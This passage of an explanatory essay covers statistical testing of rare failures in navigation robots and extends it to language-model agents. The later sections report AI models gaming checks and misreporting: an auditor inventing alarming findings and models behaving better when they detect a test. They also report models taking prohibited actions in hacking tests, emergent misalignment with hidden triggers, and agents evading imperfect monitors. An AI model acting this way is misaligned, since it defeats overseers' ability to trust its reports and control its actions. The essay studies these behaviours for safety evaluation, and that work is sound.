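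The calculation makes two assumptions that often fail. One is that *p* stays the same as hazards are added. When hazards interact, avoiding one may push the robot towards another, so a rate measured around isolated hazards is too low. If crowding raises *p* to 0.3%, the chance of at least one failure among 500 hazards is 78%.

The other assumption is that failures are independent. Suppose the robot's camera fails in 0.1% of episodes, and the robot hits all 500 hazards in those episodes and none otherwise. Its failure rate per hazard is still 0.1%, and it still averages half a collision per episode, but only one episode in a thousand has a collision. If *p* is 0.1% at every hazard, the chance of at least one failure among 500 can be anywhere from 0.1% to 50%, depending on how the failures are related.

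A tester can check whether hazards interact by predicting the failure rate in dense scenes from the rate in sparse ones, then comparing the prediction with the measured rate. In Azad and colleagues' tests, ClearNav collided on 1 of 128 flights with 10 obstacles. If every further 10 obstacles added the same independent risk, it would collide on 6.1% of flights with 80 obstacles, and the measured rate was 6.2%. The match is probably luck, because the prediction rests on a single collision. The 95% confidence interval for the rate with 10 obstacles is 0.02% to 4.3%, so the prediction for 80 obstacles could be anything from 0.2% to 30%.

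### What a clean record can rule out

A policy with failure rate *p* has a probability of $(1-p)^n$ of completing *n* runs without a failure. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. With five obstacles, ClearNav had no collisions in 128 flights, so its true collision rate could be as high as 2.3%.

Even that bound assumes the 128 flights were independent, but they consisted of eight flights in each of 16 scenes. If the scene entirely determined the result, there would be only 16 independent trials, and the bound would be 17%.

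Tests on real robots are usually much smaller. *Quadrotor Navigation using Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2025) reports 20 real drone flights, covering 589 m, without a collision. With 20 flights, the exact upper bound on the collision rate is 14%. The same policy succeeded in 86% of simulated trials, and a drone with that success rate would still have about a 5% chance of completing 20 flights in a row.

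In *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a drone trained only among stationary obstacles made ten real flights without hitting an obstacle that moved at 0.5 m/s. Ten flights without a collision are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%. In simulation with dense moving obstacles, the drone succeeded in only 64 of 100 trials, so the real flights would have been a poor guide to how it performs among many moving obstacles.

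Small samples also make it hard to detect an effect of density. *Rendering-Free Event Frame Simulation for Fast Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Robot Navigation* (2026) reports successes in 5 of 5, 5 of 6 and 4 of 6 real flights across three arenas. Both failures in the densest arena happened inside cluttered pockets. This fits the failures in simulation, so density may well be the cause. But if the first arena and the densest one were equally dangerous, the two failures in their 11 flights would both fall in the densest one 27% of the time.

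It takes about 300 runs without a failure to show that a failure rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. Detecting a change takes more runs. A tester needs about 2,300 in each condition to have an 80% chance of noticing that a collision rate has doubled from 1% to 2%.

### How many times to train the policy

More test runs make the estimate for one trained policy more precise, but retraining the same algorithm with a different random seed may produce a policy that behaves differently. Supporting a claim about a training method therefore requires testing several policies trained with different seeds.

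In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues trained eight algorithms with 20 seeds on the easiest level of all eight tasks and calculated how the 95% confidence interval for the final score narrows as seeds are added. The table gives half the interval's width as a percentage of the mean, averaged over algorithms, tasks, and both reward and cost.

| Seeds | Half-width of the interval |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 90% |
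| 3 | 40% |
| 5 | 22% |

With five seeds, an average cost of 25 would typically have an interval from 19.5 to 30.5, so it would be unclear whether the method meets a limit of 25. The benefit of adding seeds depends on the task. With ten seeds, the interval's half-width was around 5% in Point Goal and around 30% in three other tasks, where some training runs failed to produce a useful policy.

A narrow interval from a few seeds can also be misleading. In two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results.

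Extra test episodes can't make up for too few seeds. Suppose a method's policies collide in 10% of episodes on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between seeds. Three seeds with 1,000 test episodes each give a standard error of 2.9 points. Running 10,000 episodes per seed leaves the standard error at 2.9, while using ten seeds with 1,000 episodes each reduces it to 1.6.

Policies trained with different seeds may differ more after a change of hazards, since nothing in training makes them behave alike under the new conditions. The differences did grow for the uncapped version of Zhang and colleagues' crowd robot.

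### Finding rare failures faster

Liu and Feng (2024) explain in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* why safe systems are hard to test. Most driving data contain almost no information about dangerous events, and any improvement in safety makes those events rarer. If a failure has probability *p*, a tester needs about 1/*p* runs to expect to see it once, and about 30/*p* to estimate its rate to within 30% at 90% confidence.

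*Importance sampling* reduces this number by making dangerous situations more common in the test and then correcting for having done so. If a scene *x* has probability $P(x)$ in ordinary conditions and $q(x)$ in the test, each failure counts with weight $P(x)/q(x)$:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[\text{failure in }x_i]\;\frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Suppose a pedestrian steps out suddenly in one of every 10,000 ordinary episodes, and the robot then hits them 20% of the time. The true collision rate is 2 in 100,000 episodes. The tester makes pedestrians step out in half of 1,000 test episodes and sees about 100 collisions. Each collision gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0002/1,000, which is again 2 in 100,000. The standard error is about 10% of the estimate. Ordinary testing would need more than five million episodes for the same precision.

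The method is unbiased only if the test can produce every kind of failure that ordinary conditions can. If the tester forgets that ladders sometimes fall, the estimate will leave out those accidents, and the results won't show the omission. Including them too rarely is almost as bad. Suppose a falling ladder always causes a collision and has a probability of 1 in 100,000 in ordinary episodes but 1 in 10 million in the test. A test of 1,000 episodes will almost certainly miss it, and the estimated collision rate will be 2 in 100,000 instead of 3. If a ladder does fall, its weight of 100 raises the estimate to 10%.

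*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to language models, calls this problem under-coverage. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) notes that estimates become less stable when failures fall in several separate regions. Dense scenes are likely to have many such regions, since each group of hazards can trap the agent in a different way.

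Changing many hazards at once causes another problem, because the weights multiply. Suppose the tester alters the behaviour of 50 pedestrians, and each alteration multiplies the run's weight by 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. The weights still average 1, but their variance is about 70,000, so a few runs with enormous weights determine the result.

*Adversarial search* looks for scenes that make the agent fail, without tracking how likely those scenes are. It is good for finding faults to fix, but the share of failures in the scenes it finds is not a failure rate. The search may also create situations that no driver could escape. Beard and Baheri (2022), in *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems*, warn that searchers based on reinforcement learning tend to exploit failures they have already found and leave much of the space of failures unexplored. As a result, many of the collisions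 such a search finds may be versions of the same fault.

A search that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety, because the searcher may have failed to learn. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained simulated cars to make an automated car crash. With ordinary reinforcement learning, these attackers made no progress. The same network succeeded when it was trained only on the dangerous moments, which excluded 99.3% of the time steps. In one crash, three cars worked together to surround the automated car.

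*Dense reinforcement learning*, as Feng and colleagues call their method, can also estimate crash rates when combined with importance sampling:

1. The surrounding cars drive as people do, according to a model built from recorded traffic.
2. At each step, a formula estimates how likely a crash is within about a second.
3. When the situation is critical, a neural network sets the probability that the most dangerous nearby car makes a hostile manoeuvre, such as cutting in.
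4. The method weights each crash by how likely the whole episode would have been in ordinary traffic.

Only one car departs from normal behaviour, and only at critical moments, so the weight has few factors and varies much less. On a simulated two-lane highway, the automated car crashed about once in six million ordinary trips of 400 m. Estimating that rate to within 30% would take 190 million ordinary trips, but took an average of 91,000 with the trained traffic. Feng and colleagues also drove a real car among virtual cars on two test tracks. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, about 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) extends the approach by adapting the traffic to the car under test.

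The method can still underestimate danger. When Feng and colleagues collected training data with the same policy they were training, the resulting test underestimated the crash rate, so they used a separate, fixed policy to collect the data. If the formula for critical moments overlooks a dangerous situation, the other cars keep driving normally there, and a short test will probably miss the crash. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) find in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems* that existing methods for predicting such moments either raise too many false alarms or miss real dangers.

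The estimate is unbiased only with respect to the model of ordinary traffic, so if traffic becomes denser, the tester needs a new model. Feng and colleagues varied the road's shape and the movements of other cars, but left weather, road equipment and temporary events for later work, so their test can't show what happens when a city's traffic lights go out.

### When San Francisco's traffic lights went out

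On 20 December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that Waymo driverless taxis froze during rides across the city. Videos showed several stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's own account, supports reading this as a change in hazard density. The cars already treated dark traffic lights as four-way stops, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But they occasionally requested confirmation before proceeding. With so many lights out at once, requests came in faster than the company could answer them, and the delays added to the traffic jams. Waymo says the confirmation procedure had worked in smaller outages.

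A test of one car at one dark traffic light would probably not have revealed the problem, because the cars all relied on the same limited staff for help. Suppose the staff can answer 60 requests a minute. If 20 arrive each minute, hardly any car waits. If 90 arrive, the backlog grows by 30 a minute, and after 20 minutes a new request has to wait 10 minutes. The cars and intersections are the same as before, but the failures are no longer independent. Methods that make an agent safer by letting it ask a mentor have the same weakness if the mentor serves many agents.

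Waymo describes delays and congestion but no collisions, so counting only collisions would have missed the failure. The freezing was not harmless, since Waymo paused its service partly to keep its cars from obstructing emergency vehicles. Waymo reports 7,000 successful crossings but not how many cars stalled or how long the delays lasted, so readers can't calculate a failure rate from its account.

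Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". This should reduce freezing, but a car that requests human help less often may also make a mistake that a person would have caught. A test of the update must therefore expose many cars to dark traffic lights at the same time and count violations as well as delays.

The company has since had trouble with a different kind of change. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that California barred its cars from the state's freeways from 11 November 2026. The state's motor vehicle department cited the cars' repeated entry into active construction zones, which had continued despite corrective measures. In one incident, three Waymo cars drove into the same closed section of Highway 101. Waymo says nobody was hurt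 and nothing was hit. The three cars probably ran much the same software, so a tester should be wary of counting them as three independent trials.

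## What the robot findings imply for language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses the actions. The model reads a task, takes an action such as running a command, editing a file or clicking on a web page, then reads the result and chooses the next action. Although it has no body, the agent can delete a customer's records, use a password it happens to find, or fake the result its user wanted. To compare it with a robot, we can count each opportunity to do something like this as a hazard.

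| Robot | Language-model agent |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A chance to do harm or to cheat |
| Hazard density | The number of such chances in a task |
| New layout | A familiar chance in an unfamiliar place, such as a password in a spreadsheet |
| New type of hazard | A tool or situation absent from safety training |
| Cost | A penalty when a monitor detects a violation |
| Freezing | Refusing a harmless task, or asking for permission at every step |

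An agent that has to repair a program until its tests pass may be able to take shortcuts. It can edit the tests instead of the program if it has write access to the test file, or copy the repaired version if someone has already published it. An agent that behaved well in training tasks with one such shortcut may or may not behave well in a project with twenty. The robot results apply to this case only where the same mechanisms operate.

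### Mechanisms that carry over

Reward training works on averages for language models too. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses an agent that earns reward for completing a mission and pays a penalty when an imperfect monitor detects a violation. A simple version of the incentive goes like this. Let $p_h$ be the chance of success by honest work, $p_c$ the chance by cheating, *R* the reward, *q* the chance that the monitor notices and *P* the penalty. Cheating pays on average when

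$$qP<(p_c-p_h)\,R$$

Suppose honest work succeeds 40% of the time, cheating succeeds 95% of the time, success earns a reward of 1, and the monitor catches 30% of cheats. To make honest work the better choice, the penalty for being caught has to exceed 0.55/0.3, or about 1.8. If the agent then finds ways to cheat that the monitor catches only 5% of the time, the penalty has to exceed 11.

Safety-Gymnasium's simulator records every step inside a hazard zone, so a robot can reduce its recorded violations only by staying out. An agent facing an imperfect monitor can also reduce them by becoming harder to catch, and Baum concludes that more training can therefore make it less safe. With a fixed budget, training among more hazards makes a robot more careful at each one. Training among more chances to cheat may do the same for a language model if the monitor is good, but a poor monitor could reverse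 the effect, because the model gets more practice at evading it.

Language-model agents probably have the problem of thin margins too. A penalty for detected violations gives an agent no reason to avoid searching a server for passwords it doesn't need, as long as it never uses one. Penalizing the search itself would be the equivalent of Hao's proximity penalty. This extrapolates from the robot arm, and a language model may already have learned from ordinary text that such a search is suspicious.

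Different rules can also fit the same training data. "Don't cheat", "don't cheat in conversations" and "don't cheat where the grader would notice" all produce the same behaviour if every safety example is a conversation with an attentive grader. Most of the direct evidence on language models concerns this problem.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The geometry of the robot case does not carry over to language-model agents. Karaman and Frazzoli's bird hits a tree when it flies above the critical speed because the gaps are too narrow for it. Twenty chances to cheat don't block the honest way of doing a task, and the agent can nearly always stop and report that it is stuck. An agent that can edit a test file, for example, is not in an inevitable collision state. There are exceptions, such as an agent that halts halfway through moving a database and leaves it unusable.

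Chances to do harm can still interact in another way, by combining. A password and access to the server that requires it may each be useless alone but together allow a break-in. Five such items form 10 pairs, and twenty form 190. Failures that need a combination could therefore rise faster than the number of items, just as robot failures caused by close pairs of obstacles rise faster than the number of obstacles, though for a different reason.

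The strongest objection to the comparison is that language models already have broad knowledge of what is dangerous. A robot trained without acid has no information about it, whereas a language model's training text covers acid burns, fraud and deleted databases. Unmarked harm, the hardest problem for the robots, should therefore be much less common for language models. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes a related case about models that have learned to follow instructions but have not yet gone through reinforcement learning. It describes them as cooperative and arguably better-intentioned than the median human in many respects, as long as they stay close to their training distribution, and it places the highest risk in the reinforcement learning that follows.

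Knowing about a danger isn't enough to make an agent avoid it, however. The UK government's AI Security Institute counted how often models cheated in its tests of cyber skills. It defined cheating as going outside the permitted scope or taking an explicitly prohibited action, and it did not prompt any model to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models did so. The Decoder reports that one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out, and that another, Claude Mythos Preview, also recognized the rules but made exceptions and treated its actions as acceptable.

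A lack of knowledge can't explain the violation in these cases, because the models had the rule in front of them and reasoned about it, unlike the robot, which didn't know that breaking vases was bad. According to The Next Web, when testers later questioned the models about their cheating, fewer than half of the answers described it as wrong. They may have judged their behaviour poorly or been unwilling to admit it.

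The tests are demanding because the task was to break into a computer, and only certain methods were forbidden. A model that confuses permitted and prohibited hacking might still treat emptying a bank account as clearly forbidden. So the results show that prior knowledge is not sufficient, but it may still prevent many other kinds of harm.

### Safe in conversation, unsafe in code

If a model learns "behave well in conversations" instead of "behave well", a test that changes only the setting should reveal it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues ran many such tests in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). They studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without warning the user, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions too. It may then praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. They checked whether several remedies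 proposed by developers remove the bad behaviour or confine it to certain settings.

In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which 20% were for fish and contained poison, while the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model never gave a misaligned answer when asked how to make a quick buck, but it did 4.3% of the time when the question specified the maritime industry. It gave harmless suggestions to a user bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip. These questions had nothing to do with recipes, so the model had learned a broader and stranger rule than putting poison in fish recipes.

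Another experiment mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. The testers asked the same eight questions both in an ordinary format and with an instruction to write the answer as a string of text in the programming language Python. The table shows how often the answers were misaligned.

| Model | Insecure code in training | Ordinary format | Python format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
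| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Testing only in the ordinary format would have revealed almost nothing wrong, even in a model whose training data were 90% insecure code. Reducing that share to 20% also made little difference for GPT-4o in the Python format, lowering the rate by less than three points.

Training on the two kinds of data in sequence worked far better. After training on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers in the Python format only 0.41% of the time. Some of the problem remained, since this was about ten times its rate in the ordinary format and the original model's rate was zero. Still, the rate was low, and safety training in conversations evidently carried over to the coding format here. As with the curriculum agents, behaviour at the end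 of training depended heavily on the last stage.

Dubiński and colleagues point to the same pattern in an earlier Anthropic experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), whose setting was closer to the training of a real product. The models had learned to exploit flaws in their reward during reinforcement learning, and became misaligned more broadly. Safety training on chat-like prompts then reduced misalignment to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the misalignment remained on agentic tests, where the model acts instead of just answering.

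Much more of the problem remained there, though 70% is the highest figure on any of the tests, not an average. Misbehaviour that a model discovers and practises while acting may be harder to remove than misbehaviour it copies from a few thousand examples. The tests also differed, since a question in Python format is still a question. Neither experiment varied the number of opportunities for harm, so both are evidence about new settings, which correspond to new layouts in the robot experiments, but not direct evidence about hazard density.

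### Explaining the bad behaviour away

The Anthropic experiment also included a remedy called inoculation prompting, which adds a training instruction that the bad behaviour is acceptable, for example that exploiting the tests is allowed in this task. Exploiting them is then weaker evidence that the model is the kind of assistant that cheats. Dubiński and colleagues report that this reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% and that Anthropic began using it to train its Claude models.

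In their experiments, inoculation often left a trigger behind. They trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, among 3,000 harmless examples, with an inoculation instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Without an instruction at test time, most of the models hardly ever called themselves Hitler. With the training instruction, they nearly always did, compared with 31% for models trained without inoculation. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers. A different inoculation instruction suppressed the persona much more thoroughly, so the size of this effect depends on the wording.

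Two changes weakened the triggers. When GPT-4.1 learned from deliberately false trivia answers it had written itself, the training instruction later produced misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the trivia answers. When DeepSeek-V3.1 learned from another model's answers, adding that model's written reasoning reduced the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. Reinforcement learning usually has both features, since the model learns from its own attempts and reasons before it answers. This may be why inoculation worked better at Anthropic. But the experiments trained models to imitate examples on a small scale, so they only approximate reinforcement learning.

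### When good behaviour carries over

Training on good behaviour can also transfer. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) describes work in which OpenAI rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness and corrigibility (accepting correction) in realistic scenarios. The model improved on several alignment tests outside those scenarios. OpenAI did not release its training data, so Samyani and Jozdien built their own and trained an open model, GPT-OSS-20B, for 100 steps. Each step used 32 prompts with 16 attempts at each, for a total of 51,200 attempts.

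The trained model showed the desired traits more often in areas that training had left out. It also improved on general alignment tests and became harder to corrupt with instructions to play a malicious character. The same training method had much weaker effects on two other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic data weren't good enough for those models, or that newer models had less room to improve.

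This is good evidence that training on one set of situations can teach a model something more general than a list of forbidden acts. It is weaker evidence about how agents behave under pressure. An agent that tells the truth in a new field may still falsify a log when an honest report would mean failing its task.

### Why variety can spread a bad rule

More training layouts helped the robots because a memorized route works in only one layout. Variety weakens any habit tied to a single situation and favours whatever works everywhere. For a language model, one strategy that works everywhere is to find out what the grader rewards and do that. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more diverse reinforcement learning makes such reward-seeking more likely. In the toy model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the training is diverse enough.

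A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose each kind of task has its own skill, and the model is 10,000 times as likely to start with that skill as with reward-seeking. Each of the 20 training steps doubles the weight of the task's own skill and the weight of reward-seeking, which applies to every task.

| Kinds of task | Steps per kind | Growth of each skill | Growth of reward-seeking | Skill to reward-seeking at the end |
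|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1,048,576 times | 1,048,576 times | 10,000 to 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 1,024 times | 1,048,576 times | 9.8 to 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 32 times | 1,048,576 times | 1 to 3.3 |
| 10 | 2 | 4 times | 1,048,576 times | 1 to 26 |

The calculation assumes that skills don't transfer between tasks at all, which is clearly too strict. It also applies to good general rules. "Do what the user meant" works in every kind of task, so its weight would grow just as fast, and may well start larger because of the text the model was trained on. This rule falls behind only where the grader rewards something other than what the user meant. Whether variety helps or harms therefore depends a good deal on how accurate the graders are.

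Moving the coin in a few levels worked for CoinRun, but a similar remedy is hard to apply to language-model agents. To discourage reward-seeking, a designer would need tasks in which doing what the grader rewards earns less reward, which is close to a contradiction. Such tasks can penalize only a model that is mistaken about its grader, and the model may respond by forming more accurate beliefs about the grader.

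Training can also spread a trait that nobody meant to reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to track how a trait spreads in a population. In its simplest form, the change in the average level of a trait *s* is

$$\Delta\bar s=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,s)}{\bar w}$$

where *w* is reproductive success, or here reward. Suppose 20% of a model's answers contain flattery, and these earn 0.6 on average while the others earn 0.5. If training makes answers more common in proportion to their reward, the share with flattery rises to 23.1% in one round, even if the grader never looks for it. In the paper's simulations, the equation tracked the spread of traits very well. If no answer shows the trait at the start, the covariance is zero and training can't change it.

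For language models, "few hazards" can mean few training tasks that offer a chance to cheat. If no task offers one, training can neither reward cheating nor discourage it, and the model's behaviour at its first opportunity depends on what it learned elsewhere. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could show whether adding tasks that allow cheating makes a particular model more or less honest.

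### Measuring whom a model tries to please

The toy models show only that variety could produce reward-seeking. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, looked for it in versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Their method gives two copies of the same model opposite beliefs:

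1. They write documents that look like articles and textbooks. In one set, the grader prefers a certain coding style and another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the alternative.
2. They write a second set with the two preferences swapped.
3. They train one copy of the model on each set, then give both copies the same coding tasks.
4. They subtract the rate at which the second copy uses the style from the rate for the first.

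If the first copy uses the style in 70% of its programs and the second in 20%, the grader gap is 50 percentage points. A model that ignores the grader would have a gap of zero or less. The grader and the user need to want different styles, since a model might otherwise adopt the grader's style only because it inferred that the user wanted it too.

The gap tended to widen from the early versions to the late ones, while gaps between authorities other than the grader stayed near zero. The late versions' honesty also depended much more on what they had learned about what the grader rewarded. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed for the task. Whether the late version kept the promise depended strongly on whether it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty or completing the task at any cost.

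Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models that others had deliberately trained to exploit their reward. One of these models had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The method therefore detects a large difference, but because the unmodified model also had a gap, a positive gap alone does not prove that a model has an unusual problem.

The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried and failed to reproduce it in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce reward-seeking, which would fit the toy model, but one failed replication can't show that. To test the diversity hypothesis, one could train copies of one model on two, ten and fifty kinds of task with the same number of steps and compare their grader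 gaps.

### Tests that look like tests

Unlike a robot, which drives the same way whether or not an engineer is measuring it, a language model may notice that it is being tested. If it tries to please its grader, it then has a reason to behave well. Højmark and colleagues point out that a good score therefore no longer distinguishes a model with good values from one that seeks reward.

Suppose an agent cheats on 2% of the tasks it thinks are real and 0.1% of those it thinks are tests. It recognizes 90% of tests and mistakes 5% of real tasks for tests. Its measured cheating rate in tests is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29%, but its rate on real tasks is about 1.9%, more than six times as high. Tests can also overstate misbehavior, because an agent that thinks a hacking exercise is a game may break rules it would respect on a real company's network.

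An agent can more easily recognize that it is being tested when the test contains many temptations, because few real projects combine an unlocked answer file, an exposed administrator password and a supervisor who says they will be away all afternoon. Spreading these temptations over many ordinary tasks would look more natural, but the test would have to be much longer to include them all.

Writing realistic tests is difficult even for language models. Developers increasingly use them as auditors that put another model through invented scenarios, but Rosu and Wang (2026) note in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* that these scenarios are often unrealistic. They trained a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to investigate models that had secret instructions to misbehave, and the auditor found ways to cheat. Their first reward scored how worrying the findings were, and it learned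 to manufacture alarming ones. A reward for identifying the hidden behaviour led it to report conclusions that it hadn't established.

Comparing pairs of investigations worked better, especially when half of the training cases contained no planted fault. The auditor's realism score rose from 4.6 to 14.0, slightly above the 13.1 scored by the much larger Claude Opus 4.6, though the reward did not target realism separately. Its audit quality score was 72.7. If both scales run to 100, as they appear to, the best of these auditors are fairly good at finding planted faults but still poor at looking like ordinary users.

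Testers also have to recognize cheating. UK AISI used a language model to read each record of reasoning and actions, and estimated how many cases this monitor missed by checking it against cheating that people had found. It describes its counts as lower bounds. NIST, the US standards institute, had people confirm every case of successful cheating that its own tool found in old test records, and warns that the tool may have missed some. If a monitor catches 80% of cheating, a measured rate of 4% implies a true rate of 5%. But this correction covers only the kinds of cheating that people can spot. An agent that has learned to avoid detection may cheat in ways that neither people nor the monitor notice.

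The number of scenarios tested limits what an agent's cheating rate can show. An agent that cheats in 4% of 1,000 runs, spread evenly over 25 scenarios, might cheat occasionally in all of them or every time in just one, which are different faults. If it never cheats in any of the 25, it could still always cheat in as many as 11% of similar scenarios, at 95% confidence, however often the tester repeats the original 25.

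### Forecasting behaviour too rare to see

Realistic tests with few temptations will mostly produce no violations. Running more of them is a poor solution because, as *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out, a behaviour that never appears in the samples could have a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible output, so a tester can measure how likely it was to produce a harmful one even when it didn't. There is no simple equivalent for a robot's collisions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses output probabilities to forecast the most dangerous prompts a model will meet after release.

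Suppose a tester tries 1,000 prompts. On 100 of them, the probability of a harmful output is above 0.001%. On 10 it is above 0.01%, and on one it is above 0.1%. If the tester ran each prompt once, there would be only about a 1% chance of seeing a harmful output. But each time the risk threshold rises tenfold, the number of prompts above it falls tenfold. If this pattern continues, one prompt in 100,000 carries a risk above 10%, and a million prompts from users will include about ten of those.

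The published method fits a curve to the extreme end of the measured values in a more principled way. It successfully forecast how often dangerous prompts would occur when none had appeared in the evaluation. The choice of curve made a large difference. A log-normal curve, a common choice for skewed data, moderately underestimated the extreme values and so drastically underestimated the frequency of dangerous prompts.

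The tests of these forecasts mostly used the probability of a revealing keyword, because the probability of any complete harmful answer is tiny. An agent's violation is even harder to measure this way, because it may take thirty commands, each depending on how a computer responded to the last, and no single keyword marks it. The forecasts also assume that prompts in real use come from the same range as those in the test, so they don't cover a project that contains more temptations or an unfamiliar tool.

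### Varying the number of temptations

None of these experiments varied the number of ways to cheat while keeping the task the same, so we don't yet know whether language models that behave well around a few ways to cheat also behave well around many. A direct test would be fairly easy to build. A tester could take 200 programming tasks that the agent can solve honestly and make four versions of each, with 0, 1, 5 and 20 ways to cheat, adding harmless files so that every version has the same size and clutter.

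If the agent cheats in 1% of tasks that offer one opportunity to cheat, and each further opportunity carries the same independent risk, it would cheat in about 18% of tasks that offer twenty. If the rate is much lower, the agent may be deciding once per task whether to cheat, or so many opportunities may have made it suspect a test. If the rate is much higher, the agent may be combining opportunities, or finding several may make cheating seem normal. The tester should also count refusals, because an agent that gives up whenever it sees a password is like a robot that freezes instead of finishing its task.

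A second version of the test would make the honest solution harder without changing the temptations. By the incentive calculation above, an agent gains more by cheating as its chance of honest success falls. So an agent that resisted twenty temptations in easy tasks might still give in to a single one in a task it can't finish honestly.
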